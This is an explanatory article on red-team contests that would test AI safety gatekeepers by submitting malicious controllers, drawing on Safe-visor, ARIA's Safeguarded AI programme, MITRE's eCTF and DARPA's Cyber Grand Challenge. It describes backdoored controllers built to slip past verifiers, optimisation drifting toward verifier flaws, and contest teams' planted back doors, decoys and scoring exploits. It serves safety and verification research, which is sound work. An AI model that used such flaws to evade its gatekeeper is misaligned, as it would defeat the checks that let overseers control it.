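# Contests in which red teams submit malicious controllers to test an AI verifier

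## What is a verified gatekeeper, and why let an adversary write the controller?

A verified gatekeeper is a safeguard that sits between an AI system and whatever that system controls. It lets an action through only after a check, ideally a mathematical proof, shows that the outcome will stay within agreed limits. Control engineers have built simple versions since at least 2001, and since 2024 some AI safety researchers have proposed the gatekeeper as a general way to use powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. In a gatekeeper contest, red teams (teams of attackers) would test such a safeguard by writing malicious controllers and submitting them for checking. A team would score by producing a breach, which is a reproducible run in which the gatekeeper accepts a controller, or one of its actions, and harm follows.

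### The parts of a gatekeeper

*Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) uses a heated room as a test case. The *plant* is the system under control, physical or simulated, which here is the room with its heater. The *controller* is the program that chooses the plant's next input. In this example, it chooses a heater setting u between 0 and 0.6 every nine minutes. Many controllers are now neural networks, and a gatekeeper does not rely on any controller being safe.

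The *world model* is the mathematical description of the plant and its surroundings. For the room it is a single line, which gives the next temperature x′ from the present temperature x:

x′ = (0.978 − 0.05u)x + 2.5u − 0.022 + noise

The constants are the heater's temperature (50 °C), the outside temperature (−1 °C) and the rates at which heat moves between each of them and the room. The random noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The *specification* formally defines which behaviours the gatekeeper allows. Here, the room's temperature must stay between 19 and 21 °C for six hours, with a probability of at least 99%.

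*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a world model, a specification can only relate the AI system's inputs to its outputs. A rule like "never set the heater above 0.5" can be written that way, but "never let the room freeze" needs a model of the room.

The *verifier* decides whether a controller, or a single action, meets the specification according to the world model. It may itself use AI. To guard against errors in a complicated verifier, designers can ask for a *certificate*, evidence that a small, simple checker can test without trusting whoever produced it. The classic example from control theory is a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state of the plant a number, rather like an energy, that falls at every step as the controller brings the plant to rest. Finding such a function for a neural network may take a lot of computation,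 but checking that the number falls is usually far easier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker for formal proofs can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code.

The last part is the *interface*, which consists of the sensors, data formats, timing, arithmetic and actuators that connect the verified description to the running system. The verifier, specification, world model and interface together make up the gatekeeper. The *trusted computing base* is everything outside the proof that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

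A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a controller that violates the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every controller that meets the specification. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every controller is sound and one that accepts every controller is complete. Designers of safety systems generally protect soundness and give up some completeness, so a working gatekeeper will reject some harmless controllers.

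Soundness can also be probabilistic, for noisy plants. The verifier then gives an upper limit on the chance of failure, and it is sound if the true chance never exceeds that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. They put sound bounds at level 9 and proofs short enough for a person to read and check at level 10. Automated red-teaming, in which a tool keeps adjusting its test inputs to provoke a failure, is at level 4.

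### Checking the whole controller, or each action

A verifier can check a controller at two times. Before anyone switches the controller on, the verifier can prove that every action it could take, in every state the plant could reach, meets the specification. The controller can then run without supervision. But the number of cases to check may grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and the proof may be infeasible for a large neural network.

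The alternative is to check each action at run time, as it comes up. The verifier then has to consider only the current state and action, but it must finish checking before the action is due. A run-time gatekeeper also needs a trusted fallback to take over when it rejects an action, because a car on a motorway, for example, can't be left without a driver.

Simplex is the standard design of this type. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in 2001. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). Engineers have since applied it to aircraft flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering.

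In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a version of the Simplex architecture for neural networks and tested it on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. It has an untrusted high-performance controller, which is the neural network, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. For the pendulum, the monitor uses a region of states from which the safe controller is certain to restore balance. The network stays in control well inside that region. Near the edge, the monitor disconnects it and the safe controller takes over until the danger has passed. The calculated region is always smaller than the true one, so any error makes the monitor switch too early rather than too late. They also ran the network in an isolated part of the computer, so that an attacker who got into the network's operating system could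 not reach the safe controller.

Safe-visor, the design that Zhong and colleagues tested on the heated room, judges every input rather than waiting for the plant to approach an edge. Before the system starts, a program divides the permitted temperature range into 2,000 cells and the heater settings into 25 values. For each cell, and for each number of steps still to go, it computes the lowest achievable probability of leaving the range. The settings that achieve this minimum form the fallback, which the paper calls the safety advisor. A second component, the supervisor, then decides at each step whether to pass on the untrusted controller's input. It does so only if

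S × (1 − F) ≥ 1 − ρ

where ρ is the highest tolerable probability of failure, 1% for the room. S is the product, over all the steps so far, of the chance that each step would stay within the range. F is the chance of leaving the range in the time that remains, if the supervisor accepts this one input and hands every later step to the safety advisor. The rule works like a budget: a risky input lowers S for good and leaves less to spend later. The controller's future behaviour appears nowhere in the formula, so the supervisor needs no knowledge of how the controller works or what it is for.

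The test controller was harmful but crude, leaving the heater off all the time. The room started at 19.01 °C. In the world model, one "off" command cools it to about 18.6 °C on average, so the supervisor has to refuse. From 20.5 °C, the same command cools the room to about 20.0 °C, which the supervisor can allow if enough of the budget remains. In a million simulated runs, the controller on its own never kept the room in range for the six hours. Under Safe-visor, 99.02% of runs stayed in range, compared with 99.18% when the safety advisor alone was in control. The supervisor accepted 19.12% of the controller's inputs. Safe-visor's failure rate of 0.98% is just within the permitted 1%, but the harmful controller added only about 0.16 percentage points to the safety advisor's own failure rate of 0.82%.

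*Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extends Safe-visor to plants that face an opponent as well as noise, and proves that the limit on failure holds whatever strategy the opponent follows. In its example, a small quadrotor had to stay within half a metre of a moving ground vehicle, the opponent, along each of two axes for one minute. The team first simulated 100,000 runs with a controller that picked its inputs at random. All the runs were safe with Safe-visor, and none was safe without it. The supervisor accepted about 70% of the controller's inputs. On a physical test-bed, the team instead used a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning. The quadrotor kept to its limits, but the supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the controller's inputs on one axis and 8% on the other, which suggests that a gatekeeper can keep a plant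 safe while making almost no use of the controller it supervises. The team attributed the controller's poor performance to the mismatch between its training model and the real machine.

The distinction between the two designs is not sharp. Zhong and colleagues described Simplex as two parallel controllers for the same task, and their own fallback as one that only preserves safety. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats a limited fallback as normal in Simplex too, where the safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety. The paper reserves the term *shielding* for designs that reject or modify individual actions without replacing the controller.

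### From control engineering to AI safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* extended these ideas to AI in general. Its seventeen authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that an AI system in a safety-critical role should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, and that a world model, a specification and a verifier could together provide one. The verifier would have to approve everything the AI produced before it could be used. The guarantee would not depend on how the AI was built or whether anyone could interpret its inner workings.

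The word "gatekeeper" comes from Safeguarded AI, a programme launched in 2024 under David Dalrymple. Its funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that supports speculative research. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed building gatekeepers out of frontier AI models. Some models would help human experts write the world model and the specification, which people would then audit. Others would search for proofs and deliver certificates to a formally verified checker. A training loop would turn another model into a controller that was easy to verify, with a backup policy for when verification failed. The programme aimed to demonstrate this on a real system, such as an electricity grid or a supply chain, to help persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should run only behind such safeguards.

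ARIA has since stopped looking for a team to do the machine-learning work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and that he now thought many of the necessary abilities would arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of its cyber-physical applications, which was meant to put gatekeepers on physical systems. It wrote on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the pace of progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Projects from the first phase continue to their scheduled end, and £22 million is going to eight new projects on proofs for production software and hardware.

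The revised thesis appeared in May 2026 under a new programme director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become "less likely", and that £18 million once earmarked for machine learning had moved to tools for modelling and proof. She still describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate covering their joint behaviour. But the large programme that would have produced finished gatekeepers for physical plants is gone, so anyone who wanted to attack one in a contest would probably need to get one built first.

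### Why the controller should come from an adversary

A verifier is sound if every possible controller that it would accept meets the specification. One accepted controller that violates the specification is enough to disprove soundness, so finding a thousand that meet it does not establish that the verifier is sound.

Engineers normally test a verifier on controllers built to do a job, which have no tendency to trigger the verifier's errors. If a verifier mishandles one rare combination of network weights, ordinary training may never produce that combination, and a test on ten thousand controllers trained this way could miss the error. An attacker who had read the verifier's code could build a controller with exactly those weights. The training loop in ARIA's original plan would have increased the difference between ordinary and malicious controllers, because it was meant to make controllers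 easy to verify, whereas a red team designs them to make the verifier fail.

The Safe-visor experiments have the same limitation. The Safe-visor theorems cover any controller whose inputs lie within the permitted set, but one test controller left a heater off and another picked numbers at random, so neither looked for a weak point. In the quadrotor simulations, even the ground vehicle, nominally the opponent, moved at random because Zhong and colleagues found a rational adversarial strategy too hard to derive. The proofs may well be correct, but the experiments did very little to test them.

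Testing the controller is no substitute for a gatekeeper. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could plant a backdoor in a model and make it cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. They also note that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before its release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day. A gatekeeper is attractive because it is meant to ensure safety without anyone having to find the backdoor. It must therefore work even when the controller's author planted one on purpose.

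Testing a verifier with malicious controllers becomes more important as controllers get better at optimising. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification which tracks harm well under normal conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it, and optimisation could exploit a flaw in the verifier in the same way. If controllers that pass because of the flaw happen to score higher on the task, training will drift towards them, even if nobody intends it. The case for such testing is weaker when a controller has modest ability and comes from a careful supplier. Almost nobody who runs a power grid will install a controller that an enemy wrote, so a verifier that fails only on contrived inputs may serve perfectly well in practice.

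The contest format comes partly from computer-security competitions, especially the Cyber Grand Challenge run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which programs attacked and defended software without human help. It also draws on AI control evaluations, in which a red team plays an uncooperative model and evaluators judge the safeguard by the worst result the team can produce. Combining the two to test a verifier is still a proposal, and nobody appears to have held a contest of exactly this form. Verified systems have been attacked by red teams before. Ammann recounts that in DARPA's HACMS programme, formally verified software components withstood sustained red-teaming on real machines, including a helicopter built to carry a crew.

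## What would a match consist of?

A match begins when a blue team, the defenders, hands over a finished gatekeeper with a statement of what it guarantees. Red teams then submit their controllers, and a referee runs any that the gatekeeper accepts in a simulation of the plant to see whether they cause harm. Two existing programmes have had to settle many of the questions the rules would raise. In ARIA's cybersecurity sprints, a hired red team attacks formally verified software. In the embedded capture-the-flag (eCTF) competition, student teams build secure devices and then attack each other's. MITRE, an American not-for-profit organisation that runs federally sponsored research centres, holds the eCTF every year.

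### A water tank as the plant

A water tank is simple enough to follow by hand. Its level h must stay between 1.0 and 4.0 m. At each step the controller adds an amount u, from 0 to 0.10 m, and the town's demand removes an amount d, from 0.02 to 0.06 m, over which the controller has no say. The world model is

h′ = h + u − d

The gatekeeper checks each action at run time, before anyone knows what the demand will be. It therefore tests both extremes, and permits u only if

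h + u − 0.02 ≤ 4.0 and h + u − 0.06 ≥ 1.0

The left-hand condition prevents an overflow even when the town draws as little water as possible, and the right-hand one keeps enough in the tank even when it draws as much as possible. Any other demand leaves the level between these two results, so a permitted u always leads from one safe level to another.

At every safe level, the gatekeeper has at least one action it can permit. From 1.06 m up to 4.0 m, it can permit u = 0, because the level then falls by at most 0.06 m and cannot rise. Between 1.0 and 1.06 m, it can permit u = 0.06, which replaces the largest possible demand and leaves the level far below the top. These two actions can also serve as the fallback when the gatekeeper refuses a request. So if the tank starts at a safe level and the world model is right, the tank stays safe indefinitely, whoever wrote the controller.

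When the level is between 1.06 and 3.92 m, the gatekeeper permits every u from 0 to 0.10, so it interferes only near the top and the bottom. Suppose a crude malicious controller always outputs 0.10 m. From 2.5 m, with demand at its lowest, the level rises 0.08 m a step and reaches 3.94 m after 18 steps. Another 0.10 m would take it to 4.02 m, so the gatekeeper blocks the addition and the level drops to 3.92 m. The gatekeeper can then permit 0.10 m again, which brings the level to exactly 4.00 m. The controller has used up the whole safety margin in 20 steps without causing a breach.

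### Freezing the gatekeeper

The blue team has to freeze its gatekeeper before the attack starts, so that everyone knows which version a result applies to. It publishes the code, the specification, the world model, the exact claim and every assumption behind it. For the tank, the claim might be that the level stays between 1.0 and 4.0 m under any controller, provided that it starts in that range, demand stays between 0.02 and 0.06 m, and the sensor and pump are accurate.

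The assumptions need as much scrutiny as the claim, because a blue team could protect itself by assuming away every plausible attack. In its May 2026 call for proposals, issued under Ammann, ARIA asks blue teams to name the exact properties they will prove, the trusted base and any remaining assumptions. One example target is software that manages the devices on a private network built with WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted tunnels. The proof would cover which devices may reach which others, but would assume that the tunnels work and that whoever issues identities does so correctly. ARIA judges how realistic each team's threat model is, and organisers of a gatekeeper contest would likewise have to approve the assumptions before the match.

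The organisers would also have to check that the gatekeeper is useful, because a tank gatekeeper that ignored the controller and always applied the fallback would never allow a breach. Before the attack, they should run benign controllers through it, such as one that fills the tank at night when electricity is cheap, and reject any gatekeeper that refuses too many of their requests. The eCTF organisers similarly test whether each design works, at a stage called the handoff. MITRE's *Rules* forbid a design from locking itself permanently when it detects an attack, but allow it to impose a delay of five seconds. A gatekeeper contest needs a similar rule, or a blue team could win by shutting the plant down at the first suspicious request. Some faulty designs will pass the tests anyway. MITRE may let a minor, accidental violation stand, but it can expel a team that broke the rules deliberately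 and hid it.

### What red teams may see, and how often they may try

Red teams should see everything in the gatekeeper, including its source code and proofs, because a sound gatekeeper should withstand even attackers who have read its code. MITRE gives attackers all the source code and documentation to discourage designs that depend on secrecy and to speed up the development of attacks. It also forbids teams from obfuscating their source code. The Cyber Grand Challenge had a similar form of openness, called consensus evaluation.

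Some things must stay secret. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (Ma, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025), a study of the 2023 and 2024 eCTF, explains that the shared source code leaves out the cryptographic secrets and the "flags", the hidden strings that attackers try to steal. The organisers generate these separately and add them to the finished software. In a gatekeeper contest the equivalent would be the random numbers in the referee's simulation, at least when the blue team's claim is probabilistic. The tank claim covers every sequence of demands within the range rather than giving a probability, so a red team should be free to choose the worst sequence and submit it with the controller.

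A real attacker might have much less than full access, so a breach that relied on full access could look more dangerous than it is. Organisers could address this by recording how much access each breach required. In the 2024 eCTF, attackers received different combinations of devices and information, each representing a realistic situation, according to MITRE's *Attack Phase Flags and Scenarios*.

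With full access, a red team can run its own copy of the gatekeeper as often as it likes, so a limit on official submissions mainly saves the referee's time. The attackers are limited instead by the time and computing power they have. Unlimited tries are fair to a blue team that claims the tank can never leave its range, because a sound gatekeeper would reject every unsafe controller, however many were tried.

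Letting a red team win with a single failure is unfair if the claim allows for occasional failure. Safe-visor's limit for the heated room was a 1% chance of failure. If a red team made 100 separate runs at exactly that rate, it would see at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the guarantee was true. The referee should count a breach only when the failure rate is clearly above the limit. In 10,000 runs at 1%, the expected number of failures is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, so 150 failures would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The team has to choose its controller before these runs begin, since it could otherwise test hundreds of controllers and submit the luckiest.

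### Actions, weights or code

The smallest submission is a single action and the state in which to take it, such as a request for 0.10 m when the tank's level is 3.95 m. This is a fair test of the tank's rule, which depends only on the current level and request. It would be a poor test of Safe-visor, which keeps a running budget of risk, so an attacker needs a controller that can plan over many steps.

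For a gatekeeper that checks the whole controller in advance, red teams could submit the weights of a neural network in a standard format, so that the referee loads only numbers and never runs an untrusted program. Suppose that a network controls the tank sensibly at almost every level but adds 0.10 m whenever the level is between 3.953 and 3.957 m. A verifier that tested the network only at whole centimetres would accept it, and the tank would overflow on a day of low demand. A run-time gatekeeper would accept the same network but refuse that one action when the network proposed it.

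Submitting code gives the attackers the most freedom. A program can remember earlier steps, and it can test the interface by delaying its answers or sending malformed ones. It can also attack the contest's computers. MITRE forbids attacks on its tools, its infrastructure and the secure program that loads each design onto the device, and tells teams to ask if they are unsure whether a target is allowed. A gatekeeper contest would need the same rule and a secure sandbox for the submitted programs. Code is still probably the better default for run-time gatekeepers, because a controller in service is a running program and some of the most likely faults are in how the gatekeeper communicates with it.

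### Whether the attackers must supply a certificate

Organisers could also require each controller to come with a certificate. For example, a controller for the tank might add 0.06 m when the level is below 2.5 m and nothing otherwise. Its certificate would state that when the level is below 2.5 m, the next level is no lower than the present one and no higher than 2.54 m, and that when the level is 2.5 m or above, the next level is between 2.44 and 3.98 m. A checker would only have to confirm the arithmetic behind these four limits.

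If the red team must submit a certificate with each controller, proving that it meets the specification, the blue team can enter just a small proof checker. The red team must then either forge a proof that the checker accepts or find a controller that meets the specification but still causes harm. Without certificates, the verifier has to search for the proof itself, and it will reject many controllers only because it ran out of time. The search code may also contain errors, which gives the red team more to attack.

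Until recently, requiring certificates would have excluded most entrants. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) notes that the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI has greatly reduced the work involved. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 formal specifications, off-the-shelf language models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, but only 27% in another. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These proofs all concern software, and a proof about a physical plant must also deal with noise and continuous motion. A sensible compromise might be to require certificates when the blue team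 is defending a proof checker and make them optional when it is defending a verifier meant to find its own proofs.

### The referee's simulation

The referee decides whether harm occurred, and must do so without using the blue team's world model. Suppose demand falls to 0.01 m on quiet nights and the blue team did not know this. With the tank at 4.00 m, the gatekeeper can permit u = 0.02, because demand in the blue team's model always removes at least that much. The level rises to 4.01 m and the tank overflows. The gatekeeper's calculations are correct, but the demand range they use is wrong. A referee that drew its demands from the same range would record every run as safe.

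Even a carefully built model can fail to match the machine, as Zhong and colleagues found with their quadrotor. So the referee's simulation should come from a different team than the gatekeeper, working from measurements of the plant and its technical documents.

The organisers could publish the simulation on the day the gatekeepers are frozen. Without it, red teams would waste much of their time guessing, but if blue teams saw it earlier, they would copy it into their world models, which would then no longer be independent of it. Each new round would need a different or modified plant, because the blue teams would already have seen the simulation of the old one.

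The referee's simulation can also be wrong. An overflow in a bad simulator is weak evidence about real tanks, so a blue team should be able to appeal with measurements that contradict the simulation. The eCTF mostly avoids this problem because its targets are real circuit boards. Organisers could afford to use a real water tank in the same way, but they would not be able to borrow a power grid.

### Reproducing and classifying a breach

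A red team that reports a breach hands over the controller, the starting level, the sequence of demands and anything else the referee needs to repeat the run on a clean machine. ARIA's red team must deliver reproducible evidence of every successful break. The team should also explain the attack. MITRE asks for a description detailed enough for the defenders to fix the weakness, and may take away the points for a flag if the team doesn't provide one.

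The referee then works out which part of the gatekeeper failed, starting with the blue team's published specification. If the run met the specification but harm still occurred, the specification was too weak. For instance, a controller might keep the tank's level in range but wear out the pump by switching it between off and full power at every step.

If the run violated the specification, the referee compares its own record of the true level and inflow with the readings and commands that passed through the gatekeeper. A disagreement points to a fault in the interface, such as a sensor that read 3.90 m when the level was 3.95 m. If the records agree, the fault could be in the verifier or the world model. Suppose the gatekeeper permitted an inflow of 0.10 m at 3.95 m and the level rose to 4.03 m. That implies a demand of 0.02 m, which the world model allows, so the verifier should have refused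 the command. The rise from 4.00 to 4.01 m on a quiet night points to the world model instead, because it requires a demand that the model rules out.

A breach of that last kind also falls outside the blue team's stated assumptions, and the two sides will probably argue over whether it counts. It doesn't refute the proof, but if the low demand is realistic, it shows that the proof would not have protected the town. The referee should therefore report it separately instead of throwing it out.

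### ARIA's sprints and MITRE's capture-the-flag

ARIA's call for proposals sets out an eight-week cycle. A blue team has six weeks to build a piece of security-critical software and prove its key properties. One central red team has full viewing access during those six weeks, so it can prepare its attacks in advance, and then has a week to attack the software. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees on a new target with ARIA.

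The call had a budget of £20 million, with £2.5–3.5 million for each blue team and £2–3 million for the red team. The work runs until the end of November 2027. Organisations could apply for both roles but hold only one. ARIA employs the red team under a separate service contract, so the red team does not depend on the blue teams for its fees. Because ordinary bugs should be rarer in verified software, ARIA asked red-team applicants how they would look for gaps in the specification, bad assumptions about the trusted computing base, and failures in integration and deployment. It excluded penetration-testing firms with no real engagement with formal methods.

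ARIA planned to start on 1 September 2026, so the first sprint should have ended in late October. In late November its programme page described the eight funded projects but gave no results from any sprint, so it is too early to say whether a week is long enough. In its call, ARIA expected the red team to deal with three to five blue teams at once, and eight projects may be harder for it to handle. More projects could follow, because Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists another application round that closed on 31 October.

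The eCTF has many more attackers and gives them more time. MITRE (2025) describes a six-week design phase and a six-week attack phase, with a handoff in between. In 2026, when the task was secure file storage for a chip factory, design began on 14 January, handoff began on 25 February, and the scoreboard closed on 15 April, according to MITRE's *Schedule*. Every team starts with a working reference design that has no security, and attacks it in an early exercise. The organisers of a gatekeeper contest could likewise publish a deliberately weak gatekeeper, so that red teams learn the procedure before the attack phase begins.

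In the attack phase, each captured flag is proof that a design failed at least one of its security requirements. According to Ma and colleagues, the attackers are assumed to have physical access to the boards and can tamper with the hardware or the wires between devices. Across 2023 and 2024, 47 designs passed the organisers' tests and entered the attack phase. ARIA's call excludes physical side channels, such as a chip's power consumption, and focuses on what an attacker can do by sending data.

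With that many teams, a design may face dozens of different approaches. But teams can spend their time on whichever designs look weakest, so a design that loses no flags may just have been attacked by few teams. ARIA's single red team has to examine every system, which makes the results easier to compare, though any blind spot the team has will affect all of them.

In both programmes the attackers target the defended system, whereas in a gatekeeper contest they would supply its controller. ARIA's call excludes supply-chain attacks, which would normally include a malicious controller from an outside supplier. The eCTF came a little closer in 2026, when MITRE awarded a flag if a chip-making machine accepted a design file containing a backdoor. The attacker supplied the file and the defended system had to refuse it, but the file was not a program that kept choosing actions. ARIA's nearest equivalent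 is an example target in the call, a small verified broker that limits which tools and files an AI agent can use, however the agent behaves. A red team could test such a broker by writing a hostile agent, although this is not part of the call.

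## What does the Cyber Grand Challenge teach about running such a contest?

In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven computer systems attacked each other's software and defended their own for about nine hours without human help. Some of the scoring rules led teams to do things the organisers had not intended, and both organisers and team members have since described what happened. DARPA changed many of the rules for a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025.

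### How the 2016 final worked

More than 100 teams registered, and seven reached the final. DARPA (2016) awarded $2 million to the system Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure; $1 million to Xandra; and $750,000 to Mechanical Phish, built by the university team Shellphish. The final ran for 96 rounds, according to *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's online archive of the event.

The organisers wrote 82 small network services, which they called challenge sets, and planted flaws in them. The competing systems received the compiled programs without the source code. For each service, a system could submit a replacement program, which had to remove the flaw and still do the service's job. It could also submit a proof of vulnerability, an attack for the organisers to run against a particular rival's copy.

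A proof could succeed in two ways. It could crash the program while setting two of the processor's registers to values agreed in advance, which represented an attacker taking control of the machine. Or it could extract four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data, which represented theft. Software could check either result, so the contest did not need human judges to decide whether an attack had worked.

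When a team replaced a program, the service went offline for one round while rivals downloaded the new version and looked for flaws in it. This step, which DARPA called consensus evaluation, was meant to stop teams from relying on secrecy and to expose any new bugs a repair had introduced. Brumley (2018), who led the winning team, adds in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that rivals could copy a good repair and submit it as their own.

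### The scoring formula

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, set out the formula that they designed for the contest. For each service,

score = availability × security × evaluation

They multiplied the terms, rather than adding them, so that a team could not win by excelling at only one.

*Availability* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the replacement still works. It is the lower of two marks, the share of the organisers' functional tests that the program passes and a performance mark. The performance mark falls as the program uses more memory, processor time or disk space than the original. In the qualifying round, the first 10% of extra use carried no penalty, and a program that used twice as much as the original scored zero. In the final, only the first 5% carried no penalty.

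*Security* changed more between the two events. In the qualifier, the organisers tested each replacement against their own "reference" attacks and against the attacks that other teams had submitted. If the replacement stopped none of the reference attacks, its security was 0. Otherwise,

security = 1 + ½(R + C)

where R measures how well the replacement resisted the reference attacks, up to 1, and C is 1 if it stopped every attack from other teams and 0 if it did not. A program that stopped half the reference attacks but fell to one rival would get 1.25. The qualifier was open to anyone online, and the organisers worried that a team might register fake rivals whose attacks it already knew how to block. Under this formula, blocking rivals' attacks earned nothing unless the program also stopped at least one of the organisers' own. In the final there were no reference attacks. Security was 1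 if any rival's attack succeeded in that round, and 2 if none did.

The *Evaluation* score rewarded attacking. In the qualifier, a team got 2 if its attack on the original program worked and 1 otherwise. In the final, a team got 1 plus the fraction of rivals it successfully attacked, so succeeding against two of the six rivals gave 1.33.

Price and colleagues analyzed four strategies, assuming that every program kept its full functionality and speed. For the final, they imagined just two teams, one of which did nothing.

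| Strategy | Score in the qualifier | Score in the final | Idle rival's score in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: repair and attack | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 |
| Defence only | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 1 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

A team that left the flawed program alone scored nothing in the qualifier, no matter how well it attacked. In the final, a team that did nothing and was not attacked scored as much as one that had repaired the program perfectly.

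### Why the final dropped the reference attacks

The organisers had a sensible reason to start leaving all the attacking to the teams. They expected teams to keep rewriting their programs as attacks came in, and an attack written for the original program was unlikely to work on a rewritten one.

The teams found few attacks that worked, proving only 20 of the 82 challenge sets vulnerable. The other 62 also contained planted flaws, but a team that never repaired them kept its full security score.

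When a team replaced a program, its service went offline for a whole round. A team whose service works perfectly and which launches no attacks scores 2 in a quiet round and 1 in a round when a rival's attack succeeds. If a rival is already getting through, the team gives up 1 point by going offline for a round, and a good repair then earns back 1 point in every later round. If no attack ever comes, the team has given up 2 points and gained nothing. Three-quarters of the services were never successfully attacked, so it was better to wait until a rival got through before replacing a program.

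Several teams replaced services without waiting for an attack. One system replaced all but three of its services, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them. Brumley's team, which built Mayhem, was more cautious. It estimated that a repair that slowed a program by more than 5% could be worse than leaving the flawed original in place.

Price and colleagues concluded that the best plan would have been to replace a program only after a successful attack on it. But Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, explain that a system could hardly tell when an attack had succeeded, because crashes in its own programs were not a reliable sign. Their system made more successful attacks than any other and lost fewer services to rivals, yet finished third. They later calculated that they would have won if it had repaired each service just after attacking it, on the assumption that rivals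 would soon steal the attack.

The final seems to have penalized inaction very little. A rough estimate from DARPA's round-by-round scores is that a system that did nothing would have finished with about 258,500 points (the published scores are multiplied by 100), more than the 254,452 that earned Mechanical Phish third place. This estimate may be somewhat high, because it leaves out attacks that failed only because every target had already been repaired. Price and colleagues accept that reference attacks might have given teams more reason to defend, and would have better shown what the systems could repair.

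### Strategies the organisers did not want

Launching attacks carried no penalty, and a team could launch up to ten a round at each rival's copy of a service. A few systems launched attacks whenever they could, even when they had none that worked. One of them guessed at the secret bytes and was right once, but on at least two occasions it replaced working attacks with guesses. Even failed attacks had some use, since they gave rivals more traffic to analyse and could hide the real ones. The main reason to hold back was that rivals could steal an attack. Wiens (2017), in *CGC Wrapup Video*, recalls that teams received almost all the traffic to their own servers and could replay a rival's attack.

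Another team added an endless loop to its attacks. After stealing the secret bytes, each attack kept the victim's processor busy, which could slow the victim's other services and lower their availability. The organisers had capped the number of attacks to prevent such overloading, but had not foreseen that a single successful attack could cause it. They never measured how much damage the loops caused.

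The performance penalty was meant to favour precise repairs over general-purpose defences, which make any program harder to exploit without fixing its flaw. But the services were so small that even a modest repair could seem to add a large overhead, so the organisers padded them with an unnecessary PDF file and code that computed a checksum over it. Teams could remove the padding and use the resources this saved for general-purpose defences. In *CGC Monitor*, a talk on the contest's monitoring system, Thompson and Vidas (2018) say that the patches were generic and didn't really fix the bugs.

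The system Rubeus added a decoy to most of its replacement programs. The decoy was an easy flaw that could be reached on the kind of machine a rival would use for analysis, but not on the contest's own hardware. The program checked what processor it was running on to decide whether to expose the flaw. Some rivals abandoned working attacks to pursue it. The decoy also hurt Rubeus, because the code that decided whether to expose the flaw seems to have been faulty. Thompson (2018), in *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event*, found that it crashed the services many times and reduced their availability.

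Several teams also hid back doors in their replacement programs to punish anyone who copied them. Shellphish put one in every program it submitted. Anyone who sent the right four bytes received a puzzle that could be solved within the ten-second limit only with answers worked out beforehand, which Shellphish had. No team ran a rival's back-doored program, so the contest gives no evidence on whether a system would have noticed a back door before installing the program.

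Consensus evaluation suffered from the same kind of trick. Shellphish filled its programs with code designed to stall or exhaust rivals' analysis tools, and assumed that other teams had done the same. It considered rivals' programs too dangerous for its heavier analysis, so it gave them only a quick look. Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that a rival's repair had accidentally introduced. This could mean either that the repairs were good or that hardly anyone examined them. MITRE's ban on obfuscated code in the eCTF is a better basis for open inspection than just handing over the files.

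### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest used real open-source software written in C and Java, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Competing systems could also use large language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the code and results of all seven finalists. The scored part of the final contained 48 challenge projects, and the organisers planted 63 flaws in them. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and the systems ran on their own for about 143 hours.

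Each team's system searched the same projects for flaws and submitted proofs and repairs to the organisers, rather than attacking the other teams. A proof was worth up to 2 points and a repair up to 6, and these values fell by as much as half as the deadline approached. The teams still tested each other indirectly. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a repair counted only if it stopped every known proof of that flaw. Repairs were therefore tested against the organisers' reference attacks again, and now also against proofs from any of the teams.

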